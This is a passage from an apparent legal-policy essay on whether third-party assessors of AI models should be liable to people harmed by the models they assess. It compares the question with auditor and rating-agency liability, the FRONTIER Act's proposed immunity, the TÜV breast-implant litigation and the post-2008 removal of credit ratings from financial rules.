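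The reply is convincing when lawmakers adopt an assessor's work without its asking, but much less so when the assessor applies for the role. An organization that seeks approval under Connecticut's pilot knows that juries may hear about its verifications, and it proposes the acceptable level of risk itself. It could fairly be held to the standard in the Bathurst case, which is that it had reasonable grounds for its opinion and took reasonable care in forming it. It should not have to guarantee that no verified model ever injures anyone.

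Before enacting a presumption, legislators could ask the likely assessors to sign a statement of what the court would presume, for instance that the developer took reasonable care to prevent cyberattacks on hospitals. If no competent assessor will sign it, a court has no good reason to presume it.

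## Who is liable when an assessed system causes harm

The patient in the hospital case signed nothing, so no clause in the contract between the developer and the assessor can take away her right to sue either of them. But she may still recover nothing if a statute shields the developer or the assessor, a court decides that the assessor owed her no duty of care, or a company that owes her damages cannot pay.

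The criminal owes her compensation too, but the police may never find the criminal, and few criminals could pay for a permanent injury. Suppose that the hospital had secured its computers properly, and that both the developer and the assessor were careless in ways that contributed to the injury. (If neither had been careless, she would normally recover nothing whether or not anyone had assessed the model, so the law on assessments would not be to blame.)

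### Where the gap opens

In the table, a "full defense" is a rule, such as a safe harbor, that defeats an injured person's claim against the developer because the model passed its assessment.

| Does the developer have a full defense? | Can the developer pay? | Can she sue the assessor? | Who compensates her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The developer, the assessor or both |
| No | Yes | No | The developer |
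| No | No | Yes | The assessor, as far as its money goes |
| No | No | No | Nobody |
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes | The assessor, as far as its money goes |
| Yes | Yes or no | No | Nobody |

If the law protects only the assessor from liability, an injured patient loses little as long as the developer can pay. She gets nothing if the developer is insolvent or the law protects it too. Even when the assessor is liable, a patient who can recover only from it is close to a liability gap, because most AI assessors are small. An assessor with $5 million in the bank could compensate one patient but not a thousand.

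A rebuttable presumption is only a partial defense, but it can have the same effect as a full one. Suppose a woman harmed by an assessed system would win $2 million if her lawsuit succeeded. She has a 40% chance of winning, and the lawsuit will cost $600,000, mostly for expert witnesses. Her expected award is $800,000, so a lawyer who is paid out of the winnings might take the case. If a presumption of reasonable care cuts her chance to 24%, the expected award falls to $480,000. That is less than the lawsuit costs, so no sensible lawyer will take the case, and she cannot afford to rebut the presumption herself.

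Whether a developer can fully compensate its victims depends on the size of the harm. Any company large enough to need a licensed IVO under the federal FRONTIER Act could easily compensate one patient. But a developer worth $10 billion that causes $50 billion of harm can pay its victims only 20 cents on the dollar. The assessor's liability therefore matters most after a disaster, although the assessor's own money would then cover a smaller share of the harm.

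### When assessors owe a duty to strangers

American courts have mostly considered this question in cases about accountants. In the 1920s, Touche, Niven & Co. certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares, a lender, relied on the certificate and lost its money.

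In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a careless slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" (quoted in Langenbucher). But the court let the lender pursue a fraud claim, reasoning that accountants who certify something as true without any real knowledge of it may be doing more than making a mistake.

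The California Supreme Court took a similar view in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Investors had put money into Osborne Computer, which made early portable computers, after Arthur Young gave its accounts a clean audit. Osborne went bankrupt in 1983, and a jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million. The court overturned the award and set out who may sue an auditor:

- Only the client may sue for ordinary negligence.
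- People whom the auditor intended to influence may sue for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that the auditor had no reasonable grounds to believe.
- Anyone who could foreseeably have relied on the audit may sue for deliberate fraud.

The court reasoned that the company's managers are the main wrongdoers when accounts are false, and that an auditor could have to pay damages far out of proportion to its fault. It also thought that investors, unlike consumers injured by defective products, could protect themselves by doing their own research, demanding better terms or commissioning their own audit.

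For negligent misrepresentation, the court adopted section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of American injury law, which judges often follow but do not have to. Under section 552, a professional who carelessly supplies false information for use in business is liable for the financial loss of people who justifiably relied on it. The claimant must belong to the limited group that the professional meant to guide, or knew the client meant to guide. The hospital patient fails this test both because her main loss is not financial and because she never saw the assessor's report.

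Section 324A of the same *Restatement* suits her much better. It deals with physical harm, and applies to anyone who undertakes to provide a service to another, whether or not for pay, that they should recognize as necessary to protect third parties. If they perform it carelessly, they are liable to an injured third party in any of three situations:

1. Their carelessness increased the risk of harm.
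2. They had taken over a duty that their client owed to the third party.
3. The harm happened because the client or the third party relied on their work.

Under the third route, the patient need not have seen the report, because it is enough that the developer relied on it when releasing the model. The second route might help her if the developer had handed its safety testing to the assessor, but many courts reject it when the outsider only supplements the client's own work. The first route is harder to establish than it seems, because courts often ask whether the careless service left people worse off than no service at all, and an assessor that misses a flaw has not made it worse.

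A federal court in Delaware applied this kind of reasoning to a safety tester in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967). A fire extinguisher had exploded and injured a man, who sued Underwriters Laboratories for approving its design. The laboratory asked the judge to dismiss the claim, arguing that it owed him no duty, and the judge refused.

The California Supreme Court showed the limits of section 324A in *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998). Women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had studied the toxicity of silicones for the company that made their implants. The court ruled against the women because the research was too general and too remote from the implants for Dow Chemical to have recognized it as necessary for their protection.

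An AI assessor looks more like Dow Chemical if it only measures a model's general abilities, and more like Underwriters Laboratories if it reports whether the model is safe to release. An assessor can therefore reduce its liability to strangers by honestly limiting the scope of its work, even though a no-reliance clause cannot bind them. For example, an assessor that plainly undertook to test only for biological weapons risks did not undertake to protect anyone from cyberattacks.

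There are good reasons to treat physical injury differently from financial loss. One false balance sheet can mislead any number of lenders, each of whom chose to take a risk in return for interest. Physical injuries have usually been fewer, and the victims seldom chose the risk or got anything for it. But AI weakens the argument that physical injuries are fewer. If thousands of criminals can misuse the same model, one careless assessment could contribute to thousands of injuries, and Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability would apply to physical harm as well.

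### The FRONTIER Act's immunity

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would largely settle the question for the assessors it licenses, called IVOs. Under section 5(q), an IVO would be immune from every federal and state claim for loss that results from, or relates to, "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The IVO only needs to have held a license at the time of the assessment. It would keep immunity for that work even if the Under Secretary later revoked its license because its plan was misleading.

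The only exception is a federal lawsuit for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have acted:

- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knowingly, without legal or factual justification; and
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

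The victim must prove all of this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely true than not". She cannot demand the IVO's internal documents, where proof of misconduct would normally be, until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge has ruled on any such request. She also loses automatically if the IVO acted consistently with its obligations under the section and with the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations.

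Even an assessor that invents its test results might escape liability for the harm. It could not claim to have complied with the rules, because the bill bans knowing misrepresentation. But if it sincerely believed that the model was harmless, the victim would struggle to prove that it had disregarded an obvious and enormous risk. The bill sets no fine for an assessor that misrepresents its findings, although the assessor could lose its license, and lying to federal officials is a crime under general law.

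Several consequences of the wording look unintended. The attack in the hospital case injured one patient. The bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50, so she could probably sue the assessor under ordinary state law. If the same attack had injured 60 patients, none of them could sue without proving willful misconduct. An assessor might argue that even the single injury "relates to" a catastrophic risk, but a court would have to read the words very broadly to agree.

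The immunity has no exception for victims who suffer only property damage, so a city that lost $2 billion of equipment could not recover even from an IVO that had deliberately lied. A developer that had compensated the victims apparently could not recover any of the money from an IVO whose careless work had misled it, because the immunity covers all claims for loss, whoever brings them.

The immunity also covers only IVOs, so the firm that performs the bill's annual compliance audit has no protection. After a disaster, victims who could not sue the IVO might instead sue the compliance auditor, even though its task was narrower.

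The developer stays liable under state negligence law, so victims go without compensation only if the developer was careful or cannot pay. The PREP Act removed people's right to sue but created a federal fund to compensate those seriously injured by the products it protects. The fund has paid few claims, but the FRONTIER Act copies the PREP Act's liability shield without providing any substitute for the right to sue.

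### A federal shield and a state presumption

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have protected the developer instead, through a presumption of reasonable care. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, gives neither party such protection.

The act treats an audit only as relevant evidence in lawsuits over a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system, so it would not obviously help an auditor if the patient sued over a careless audit. It also gives IVOs no immunity. California therefore belongs in the first row of the table if the developer can pay and the court finds that the assessor owed the patient a duty.

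The two protections would do far more harm together than either would alone. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in certain areas, but a state could probably still adopt a presumption of reasonable care, because that benefits developers and imposes no obligation on them. Victims of a catastrophe in that state would then face an immune assessor and a developer whom the court presumed to have taken reasonable care because of that assessor's work. This could happen without either legislature intending it, since each could point out that its own law left victims someone else to sue.

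### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The fullest test of a safety certifier's liability to people it has no contract with involved an insolvent French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone gel instead of the approved gel, and the German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that certified them.

TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. In March 2010 inspectors from the French health products agency visited PIP and found the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The newspaper also reported that about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants and that the agency had recorded more than 7,500 ruptures by late 2013. The women had little hope of compensation from PIP, so they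 sued TÜV.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV liable; it must pay 1,700 women €3,000 each while experts examine their cases |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV not liable |
| February 2017 | EU's top court | National law decides liability, but a notified body must act on warning signs |
| June 2017 | Germany's top civil court | TÜV not liable |
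| October 2018 | France's top civil court | Quashes the 2015 ruling and sends the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV liable, in a separate case with thousands of claimants |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | TÜV liable, though the court rejects many of the claims |
| May 2023 | France's top civil court | Confirms TÜV's breach of duty but orders a new decision on compensation |

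Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in December 2008 and removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000. The German appeal court rejected her claim, partly because TÜV's contract was with PIP and letting patients claim under it would extend TÜV's liability indefinitely, the same objection Cardozo had raised. The court also held that certification was not meant to protect patients.

Germany's top civil court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that a notified body's involvement is meant to protect the end users of medical devices. But the court refused to infer that injured users had a right to compensation, even though the EU directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance. It left that question to each country's law, provided the law did not treat such claims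 less favorably than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible.

Under the same judgment, a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But it must be alert, and if it comes across evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all the steps needed to deal with it. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected the business records.

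When Schmitt's case returned to Germany, the country's top civil court decided that TÜV had done enough. According to Langenbucher, it held that TÜV could rely on the documents PIP supplied. The court later accepted that patients may be able to sue a notified body for wrongful injury, depending on the facts, but not under the body's contract with the manufacturer.

French courts applied the same EU ruling and reached the opposite result. Distributors and several hundred patients won in Toulon in 2013, lost on appeal, and then had their claim revived by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) was the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable, three months before the Paris court ruled.

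The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) gives the best account of the evidence. PIP's purchases of the approved gel fell abruptly from 2002, and it bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records but had not falsified its records of approved gel purchases. TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department.

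The court agreed that this was an obvious anomaly and justified a surprise visit. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew that auditors were coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud. Asking the only approved gel supplier how much it had delivered would also have exposed it.

TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounded because its auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials and allow for stocks left from earlier years. It also pointed out that the implants' reported rupture rate, around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, was in line with that of other manufacturers. These points might excuse an auditor who missed a gradual shortfall, but they are not very convincing for a year in which PIP bought no approved gel.

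The victory was incomplete because the Cour de cassation sent the question of compensation to an appeal court in Lyon. It found a contradiction in the earlier appeal ruling, which had ordered compensation for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed it at an audit in November 2004. A woman who received her implants before that audit has a much weaker case, because a careful assessor would not yet have caught the fraud.

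In another ruling, the Cour de cassation found that revealing the fraud infringed women's right to have their health respected, because they faced uncertainty and the risk of earlier complications. If that infringement alone justifies compensation, far more women can claim than the thousands whose implants ruptured.

The EU judgment left room for both the German and French outcomes, although Le Quotidien du Médecin quotes TÜV's lawyer as objecting that the Paris ruling contradicted it. The German courts had seen no grounds for suspicion, whereas the French courts had the purchasing figures from a criminal investigation of PIP. A French patient could still receive compensation, and a German patient nothing, for the same audits, partly because the courts had different evidence and partly because national laws differ.

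The French rulings are useful to legislators working on AI because they hold an assessor responsible for failing to make an easy check, without expecting it to guarantee the product. Suppose a developer tells its assessor that every customer receives the model with a filter against cyberattacks, but the assessor has billing records that show a large customer paying for unfiltered access. A court could find the assessor careless for ignoring this without deciding how to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

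The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies much as the old medical devices directive did, and likewise gives injured people no right to sue them. A revised product liability directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can therefore sue its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Langenbucher notes that assessors do not count as manufacturers, so claims against them will still depend on each country's law. The patient would have a better claim against a solvent developer in the EU than in most of the United States. But if the developer became insolvent, as PIP did, she would face the same uncertainty as Elisabeth Schmitt.

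PIP also shows that compensation through liability claims can be slow. Ten years passed between the first ruling against TÜV and the Cour de cassation's confirmation that it had breached its duties. Even then, many claimants did not know how much they would receive.

### Europe's rule for rating agencies

The EU has one uniform rule on the civil liability of private assessors. Article 35a of its regulation on credit rating agencies, added in 2013, lets investors and issuers sue an agency that breaks certain rules in the regulation intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected a rating. These rules cover matters such as conflicts of interest and rating methods, so an agency is not liable merely because a rating turns out to be wrong.

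An investor must also have reasonably relied on the rating, with due care, in deciding to buy, keep or sell the rated investment. The claimant must give the court accurate and detailed information suggesting that a breach occurred. When judging whether the information is detailed enough, the court must consider that the agency may hold much of the evidence. The agency can limit its liability in advance only if the limit is reasonable and proportionate and national law allows it.

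Gross negligence is an attractive compromise for an AI law. It protects an assessor that makes an ordinary mistake in a difficult field, but not an assessor that skips its tests. The FRONTIER Act's standard is far more protective, since it would also protect a grossly negligent IVO that had no wrongful purpose.

The rest of Article 35a would not help the hospital patient, because she did not rely on any assessment. A legislator who copied it for AI would need to replace the reliance requirement, perhaps with the rule in section 324A that the developer's reliance is enough. Article 35a also leaves important terms, including gross negligence, to national law, so results can still differ between countries, as they did for the women with PIP implants. Few investors seem to have brought claims under the article.

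### The case for immunity

Supporters of immunity can argue that liability would ruin assessors, and that without protection nobody would do the work, or anyone who did would be too cautious to be useful. If they are right, immunity could benefit even the patient, because a useful assessment might prevent her injury, and she would prefer that to having one more company to sue.

It is reasonable to fear that liability could ruin an assessor. Provisional payments of €3,000 to each of the 300,000 women with PIP implants would total €900 million, before any court had assessed their injuries. Many courts let a victim collect full damages from any one wrongdoer, so if the developer is insolvent, an assessor that was 10% to blame may have to pay the full amount. Langenbucher adds that insurers cannot easily estimate the chance that a court will find an assessor at fault, because AI laws use vague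 terms and assessors must often make predictions.

Her argument against strict liability, which would make assessors pay even when they had been careful, does not show that careless assessors should pay nothing. The danger of ruin could justify a cap on damages, or a rule that assessors pay only in proportion to their fault. Suppose an assessor with $20 million in annual revenue faces a 1-in-500 chance each year of having to pay for a $5 billion disaster. Its expected cost is $10 million a year, half its revenue. A $50 million cap would cut that to $100,000 a year. Victims would lose little from the cap, since the assessor could never have paid them $5 billion.

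The rating agencies' refusal to accept expert liability in 2010 is the best evidence for the argument that there would be no market for AI assessments without protection from liability. However, the agencies would have had to prove to investors that they had taken care, and the law required their ratings immediately. An ordinary negligence rule, announced a year or two in advance, would be less demanding for AI assessors.

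TÜV's conduct, however, suggests that liability does not always drive assessors away. French courts have held it liable to thousands of people who were not its clients, yet Germany's TÜV organizations still want this kind of work. Langenbucher calls TÜV a highly likely candidate to become a notified body under the AI Act. But these are large, established companies that can spread a loss across many lines of business. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff might well stop assessing models after a single legal threat, and section 324A makes no exception for unpaid work. METR and similar organizations therefore have a better claim to protection from liability than a commercial IVO that charges for its reports.

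If a legislature decides that it cannot attract assessors without immunity, it should at least not let developers use the assessments as a defense. A developer can hardly expect a court to treat an assessment as proof of care when the assessor would not accept liability for it.

**Defensive assessment.** *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) tested whether legal pressure improved ratings by comparing corporate bond ratings before and after the act. The act ended the rating agencies' exemption from expert liability, made it easier to sue them for fraud, and increased the SEC's power over them.

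Ratings did not become more accurate. The agencies gave comparable companies lower ratings than before and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Downgrades also moved bond and share prices less, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang explain this as an attempt by the agencies to protect their reputations. An agency that fears looking too friendly to issuers may give a low rating even when its own information about the issuer is favorable, and investors then discount its low ratings. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P had the most reputation to protect.

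This is a serious warning, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of liability. Dodd-Frank changed regulation and liability together, and the agencies had just been through a scandal that would have made them cautious anyway. Fewer companies also default in a recovery, so more low ratings turn out to be false warnings, although the study controlled for the business cycle. The agencies' exposure to lawsuits rose less than the act suggested, because they avoided the new expert liability and the easier route to fraud claims proved to be of limited use. The study also covered corporate bonds, whose ratings had held up fairly well. Liability might have done more good for mortgage ratings, where the agencies had been more careless.

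The same reaction could change the results of AI assessments. Suppose, for example, that 10 of every 100 models are unsafe. An ordinary assessor misses 20% of the unsafe models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones, while an assessor who fears liability misses only 10% of the unsafe models but wrongly fails 30% of the safe ones.

| | Ordinary assessor | Defensive assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that pass | 2 | 1 |
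| Safe models that fail | 9 | 27 |
| Share of failed models that are really unsafe | 47% | 25% |

The defensive assessor stops one more unsafe model but blocks 18 more safe ones. That tradeoff would be poor for corporate bonds, because a false warning raises a sound company's borrowing costs. It may be worthwhile for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. But a failing result becomes much weaker evidence that a model is unsafe, and an official with the power to suspend a model may hesitate to do so if three out of four failing results are false alarms.

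## Removing credit ratings from law after 2008

Making assessors liable for careless work leaves the law's reliance on them in place. After 2008, governments tried the more direct remedy of removing credit ratings from the rules. In July 2010, the US Congress ordered federal regulators to do this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made the last of its changes in June 2023. State insurance regulators still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against most of its bonds.

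### The Financial Stability Board's diagnosis

Three months after Congress acted, the Financial Stability Board argued for removing credit rating agency (CRA) ratings from law in its short *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010). It objected that writing ratings into law encourages mechanistic reliance, in which a bank or fund reacts to a rating automatically instead of judging the borrower for itself.

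Mechanistic reliance on ratings can destabilize markets through cliff effects, in which a small rating change has a large consequence, and herding, in which the rules push many institutions into the same trade. The downgrades that gave many banks a reason to sell mortgage tranches at the same time could cause both. In its press release, the FSB (2010) added that official use had given ratings a "seal of approval" and that this had made banks and investors worse at assessing credit themselves.

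The FSB still saw a use for ratings, but it expected large banks to assess everything they held themselves. It accepted that small banks could not do this, and asked them to understand at least their main risks. It wanted derivatives contracts to stop automatically requiring collateral after a downgrade, because such clauses had drained AIG of cash. It also told supervisors to watch for banks grading their own investments too generously.

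Regulators were to remove a reference to ratings only once they had an alternative they could introduce safely. Mario Draghi, then chair of the FSB, warned that removal might not always be possible and would take time, according to ForexLive.

### What Congress ordered

According to the Federal Reserve's summary, Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act gave each federal agency one year to identify all its regulations that required an assessment of creditworthiness, along with any references to credit ratings, and to report to Congress. The agency then had to "remove any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" (quoted in Mollengarden, *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*) and substitute a standard it considered appropriate.

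Congress made no exception for rules in which ratings had no safe substitute. But it set a deadline only for reviewing the rules, so agencies could take as long as they liked to remove the ratings. Section 939A also covered only federal regulations, so states could keep using ratings, as could pension funds that had written them into their investment policies.

The reviews found ratings even in tax regulations, and Orrick's *Section 939A* records that the Internal Revenue Service had to remove them. The table lists the main replacements, including one that state insurance regulators made before Congress acted.

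| Rule | What the rating used to decide | What replaced it | Who applies the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' bond purchases (2012) | Whether a bank could buy a bond | A general definition of "investment grade" | The bank, subject to examiners |
| Banks' capital for securitizations (2013) | How much capital a tranche needed | A formula | The bank, using data on the loans |
| Brokers' capital (2013) | The size of the haircut on a bond | A test of "minimal" credit risk | The broker |
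| Money market funds (2015) | Which short-term debt a fund could hold | A test of "minimal" credit risk | The fund's board |
| Regulation M (2023) | Which new bonds escaped a limit on trading | A 0.055% chance of default | The bank leading the sale |
| Insurers' mortgage securities (2009 and 2010) | How much capital a security needed | Estimates of expected loss | PIMCO and BlackRock, later BlackRock alone |

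### A new meaning for "investment grade"

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had first put ratings into banking law in the 1930s, took them out of its investment rules in 2012. Under the OCC's *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings in the Regulations* (2012), a security is investment grade if the issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments over the investment's expected life. To reach that conclusion, a bank must find that default is unlikely and that it can expect full and timely repayment. According to the OCC's *Bulletin 2012-18* (2012), similar wording now governs some deposits that foreign banks must keep in the United States.

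Under the new rule, banks may use ratings as part of their analysis but may not rely on them exclusively, as the law firm Katten notes. A rating is therefore now evidence, much like an audit under California's SB 813, and is no longer conclusive. This is an improvement because an examiner who distrusts a highly rated mortgage security can now ask to see the bank's own analysis and reject that analysis if it is poor.

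The disadvantage is that the bank is judging an investment it wants to make. Two banks can also classify the same bond differently. A small bank with one analyst will presumably look up the rating and write a page that agrees with it, and an examiner will have trouble telling that page from an independent judgment.

### A formula for securitizations

A general definition would not work for bank capital, because regulators needed a number. Their 2013 capital rule replaced the ratings of tranches with a calculation called the simplified supervisory formula approach. Dodd Frank Update lists its five inputs:

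- *K*<sub>G</sub> is the capital the bank would need if it held the loans directly.
- *W* is the share of the pool that is at least 90 days late or in similar trouble.
- *A* is the share of the pool that must be lost before the tranche loses anything.
- *D* is the share at which the tranche is worthless.
- *p* is a safety factor, set at 0.5 for ordinary securitizations and 1.5 for those that repackage existing tranches.

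The formula first adjusts the capital figure for bad loans:

*K*<sub>A</sub> = (1 − *W*) · *K*<sub>G</sub> + 0.5 · *W*

Any part of a tranche that lies below *K*<sub>A</sub> needs a dollar of capital for every dollar invested. For a tranche that lies entirely above it, the capital per dollar is:

*p* · *K*<sub>A</sub> / (*D* − *A*) × [e<sup>−(*A* − *K*<sub>A</sub>)/(*p* · *K*<sub>A</sub>)</sup> − e<sup>−(*D* − *K*<sub>A</sub>)/(*p* · *K*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>]

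The exponential terms make the capital requirement fall quickly as the tranche gains protection from the ones beneath it. According to Mondaq, the regulators also set a controversial minimum risk weight of 20%, or $1.60 of capital per $100. The table shows the results for a pool of business loans that would need $8 of capital per $100 if the bank held them directly.

| Tranche | Capital per $100 with no late loans | Capital per $100 with 10% of loans late |
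|---|---|---|
| Senior: loses money after the pool has lost 20% | $1.60 | $2.12 |
| Middle: absorbs losses between 10% and 15% | $34.62 | $88.91 |

Under the 2001 rule, the middle tranche would have needed only $8 of capital if an agency had rated it BBB. The formula requires much more capital for tranches that a modest rise in losses could wipe out, which is its purpose according to A&O Shearman's *Regulatory Capital Tool for Securitization Exposures* (2015). It also raises the requirement when payments are missed, even if no agency has changed its rating. The senior tranche of a repackaged pool with the same starting capital would need $5.51 instead of $1.60, an increase that reflects what happened to CDOs.

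The formula treats a risky pool the same as a safe one until borrowers fall behind. American rules generally require the same $8 in capital for a loan to a strong company as for one to a weak, heavily indebted company. A pool containing only loans to strong companies therefore starts with the same requirement as a pool containing only loans to weak ones, although any competent agency would rate their tranches differently. A bank that wants more income can buy tranches of the riskier pool without needing more capital.

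The formula also needs up-to-date information, and the eCFR's *Simplified supervisory formula approach (SSFA) and the gross-up approach* requires a bank to have the data to calculate the inputs accurately. In a letter to regulators for the Structured Finance Association, an industry group, Bright called the formula's calibration a product of the crisis that needs updating. The group's members would benefit from lower capital requirements, but a formula does not adjust as markets change. A rating agency can revise its methods without a new federal rule.

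### The SEC's long search for substitutes

The SEC changed its rule on brokers' capital in December 2013. A broker can now take a smaller haircut on a bond if it finds, under its own written procedures, that the bond carries minimal credit risk. The SEC suggested factors to consider, including research, default statistics and credit spreads. Partnoy had wanted regulators to use credit spreads in place of ratings. A broker that doesn't want to do the analysis can take a larger standard haircut instead, which is a sensible option for small firms.

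In September 2015, the SEC also removed credit ratings from its rule on what money market funds may buy. A fund's board, or someone it appoints, must now determine that each investment presents minimal credit risk. The SEC dropped the distinction between top-rated and second-tier paper, and with it the cap on second-tier paper that had helped drive funds out of those holdings in 1991. A fund must still disclose any rating it considered. Many funds also pay an agency to rate the fund itself, and can earn the top grade only by holding highly rated paper, so for them the old limit remains as a private requirement.

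Replacing ratings was slow partly because other rules depended on the same definitions. The SEC kept a rating requirement in its definition of a "mortgage related security" while it looked for a substitute, according to Courthouse News.

The last rule to change was Regulation M, which stops banks that are selling a new security from buying it to push up its price. The SEC had exempted bonds rated investment grade because their prices are harder to manipulate. Davis Polk's *SEC removes references to credit ratings from Regulation M* (2023) counts the 2023 change as the SEC's third attempt in 15 years, so the first came before Dodd-Frank. The SEC (2023) described it as the sixth and final rulemaking needed to carry out section 939A.

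Under the new rule, ordinary bonds qualify for the exemption if the issuer's probability of default is 0.055% or less, according to Free Writings' *SEC Adopts Final Rules to Remove and Replace Credit Ratings References* (2023). The bank leading the sale must calculate this probability with a structural credit risk model, which estimates the chance that a company's value will fall too low for it to pay its debts. Asset-backed securities qualify through a particular kind of registration.

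SEC commissioner Lizarraga (2023) supported the models as a way to minimize evasion and manipulation. They are easier to check than a board's opinion, but the bank making the calculation wants the exemption. A company at 0.056%, just over the limit, also loses the exemption just as abruptly as one that an agency has downgraded. Moody's sells one of the best-known commercial models of this type, having bought its developer, KMV, in 2002. A bank can comply fully by using a Moody's estimate in place of a Moody's rating.

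### How insurers got a new model and a lower requirement

State insurance regulators had begun replacing ratings of mortgage securities before Dodd-Frank. They coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which decided in 2009 that the agencies' ratings of these securities were too unreliable to use. The NAIC hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses on securities backed by home loans, and a year later began using estimates from BlackRock, another investment firm, for those backed by commercial property.

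The NAIC chose and paid the modelers, so insurers could not shop for a more favorable estimate. The problem was how the NAIC converted the estimates into capital requirements. An insurer needed capital roughly equal to the expected loss minus any amount by which it had already written down the security.

Suppose an insurer owns mortgage securities with a face value of $100 million, carries them on its books at $88 million, and PIMCO expects a loss of 12%. The reduction in value already covers the expected loss, so the securities fall into the safest category and the insurer must hold capital of only 0.4% of $88 million, or $352,000. Under the old system, a B rating would have required 10%, or $8.8 million. If losses then reach 20%, the insurer loses another $8 million, far more than the $352,000 it had to hold.

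Capital is supposed to cover unexpected losses, but the new method covered mainly expected losses. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, found that the reform eliminated the buffer against unexpected losses on mortgage securities but kept it for other bonds. Insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded investments, especially if they were short of capital. They also bought a larger share of new mortgage securities, including risky ones.

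An earlier version of the study, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), estimated the capital saving at over $18 billion by 2010. By 2015, insurers needed about 92% less capital for these securities than they would have needed under ratings-based rules. The share of their mortgage securities rated below investment grade averaged 2.6% from 2005 to 2008. The crisis raised it to 22% in 2009, but it kept rising after the reform and reached 34% in 2015. The share in the rest of their bond holdings stayed at about 5% throughout.

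The study's best evidence that the capital rules caused this comes from the cutoffs between risk categories. A security just above a cutoff is almost as safe as one just below it, but insurers must hold considerably more capital against it. Life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell the security above the cutoff, which differences in actual risk can hardly explain.

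The NAIC had a reasonable motive to give insurers some relief. Under the old system, capital requirements for mortgage securities would have quadrupled within a year, at a time when insurers could not easily raise money. Retirement Income Journal's *‘Capital Arbitrage’ Helped PE-Led Insurers* summarizes research by Kirti and Sarin, who credit the change with preventing insurers from dumping their holdings. Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, likewise found that insurers became less likely to sell distressed securities. But they also found that insurers could save a lot of capital by buying low-rated mortgage securities, and that those with the most to save were more likely to buy them.

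Becker and his coauthors argue convincingly that preventing a fire sale did not require relief on new purchases. They also note that large life insurers benefited most, which is consistent with industry influence on the design but doesn't prove it.

The NAIC's switch from ratings to PIMCO's estimates shows that replacing an assessor gives the regulated industry an opportunity to weaken the requirement at the same time, and that the change of assessor can make the weakening harder to notice. The estimates were not necessarily worse than ratings, and the NAIC could have combined them with an adequate buffer.

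The reform also left one company estimating losses for both kinds of security after BlackRock replaced PIMCO in 2016. BlackRock and PIMCO both manage large bond portfolios of their own, so Becker and colleagues checked whether the estimates favored the two companies' holdings and found no unusual pattern. But an unintentional error in BlackRock's model would affect every insurer that owned the securities, and there would be no second set of estimates to reveal it.

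### Europe and Basel kept ratings

The EU chose to change how institutions use ratings before removing them from its laws. Regulation 462/2013, which also made agencies liable to investors, requires banks, insurers and funds to assess credit risk themselves and bars them from relying "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. It required EU authorities to remove references to ratings that encouraged such reliance from their guidelines. It also set a goal of deleting all regulatory references to ratings from EU law by 2020, provided that suitable alternatives were found.

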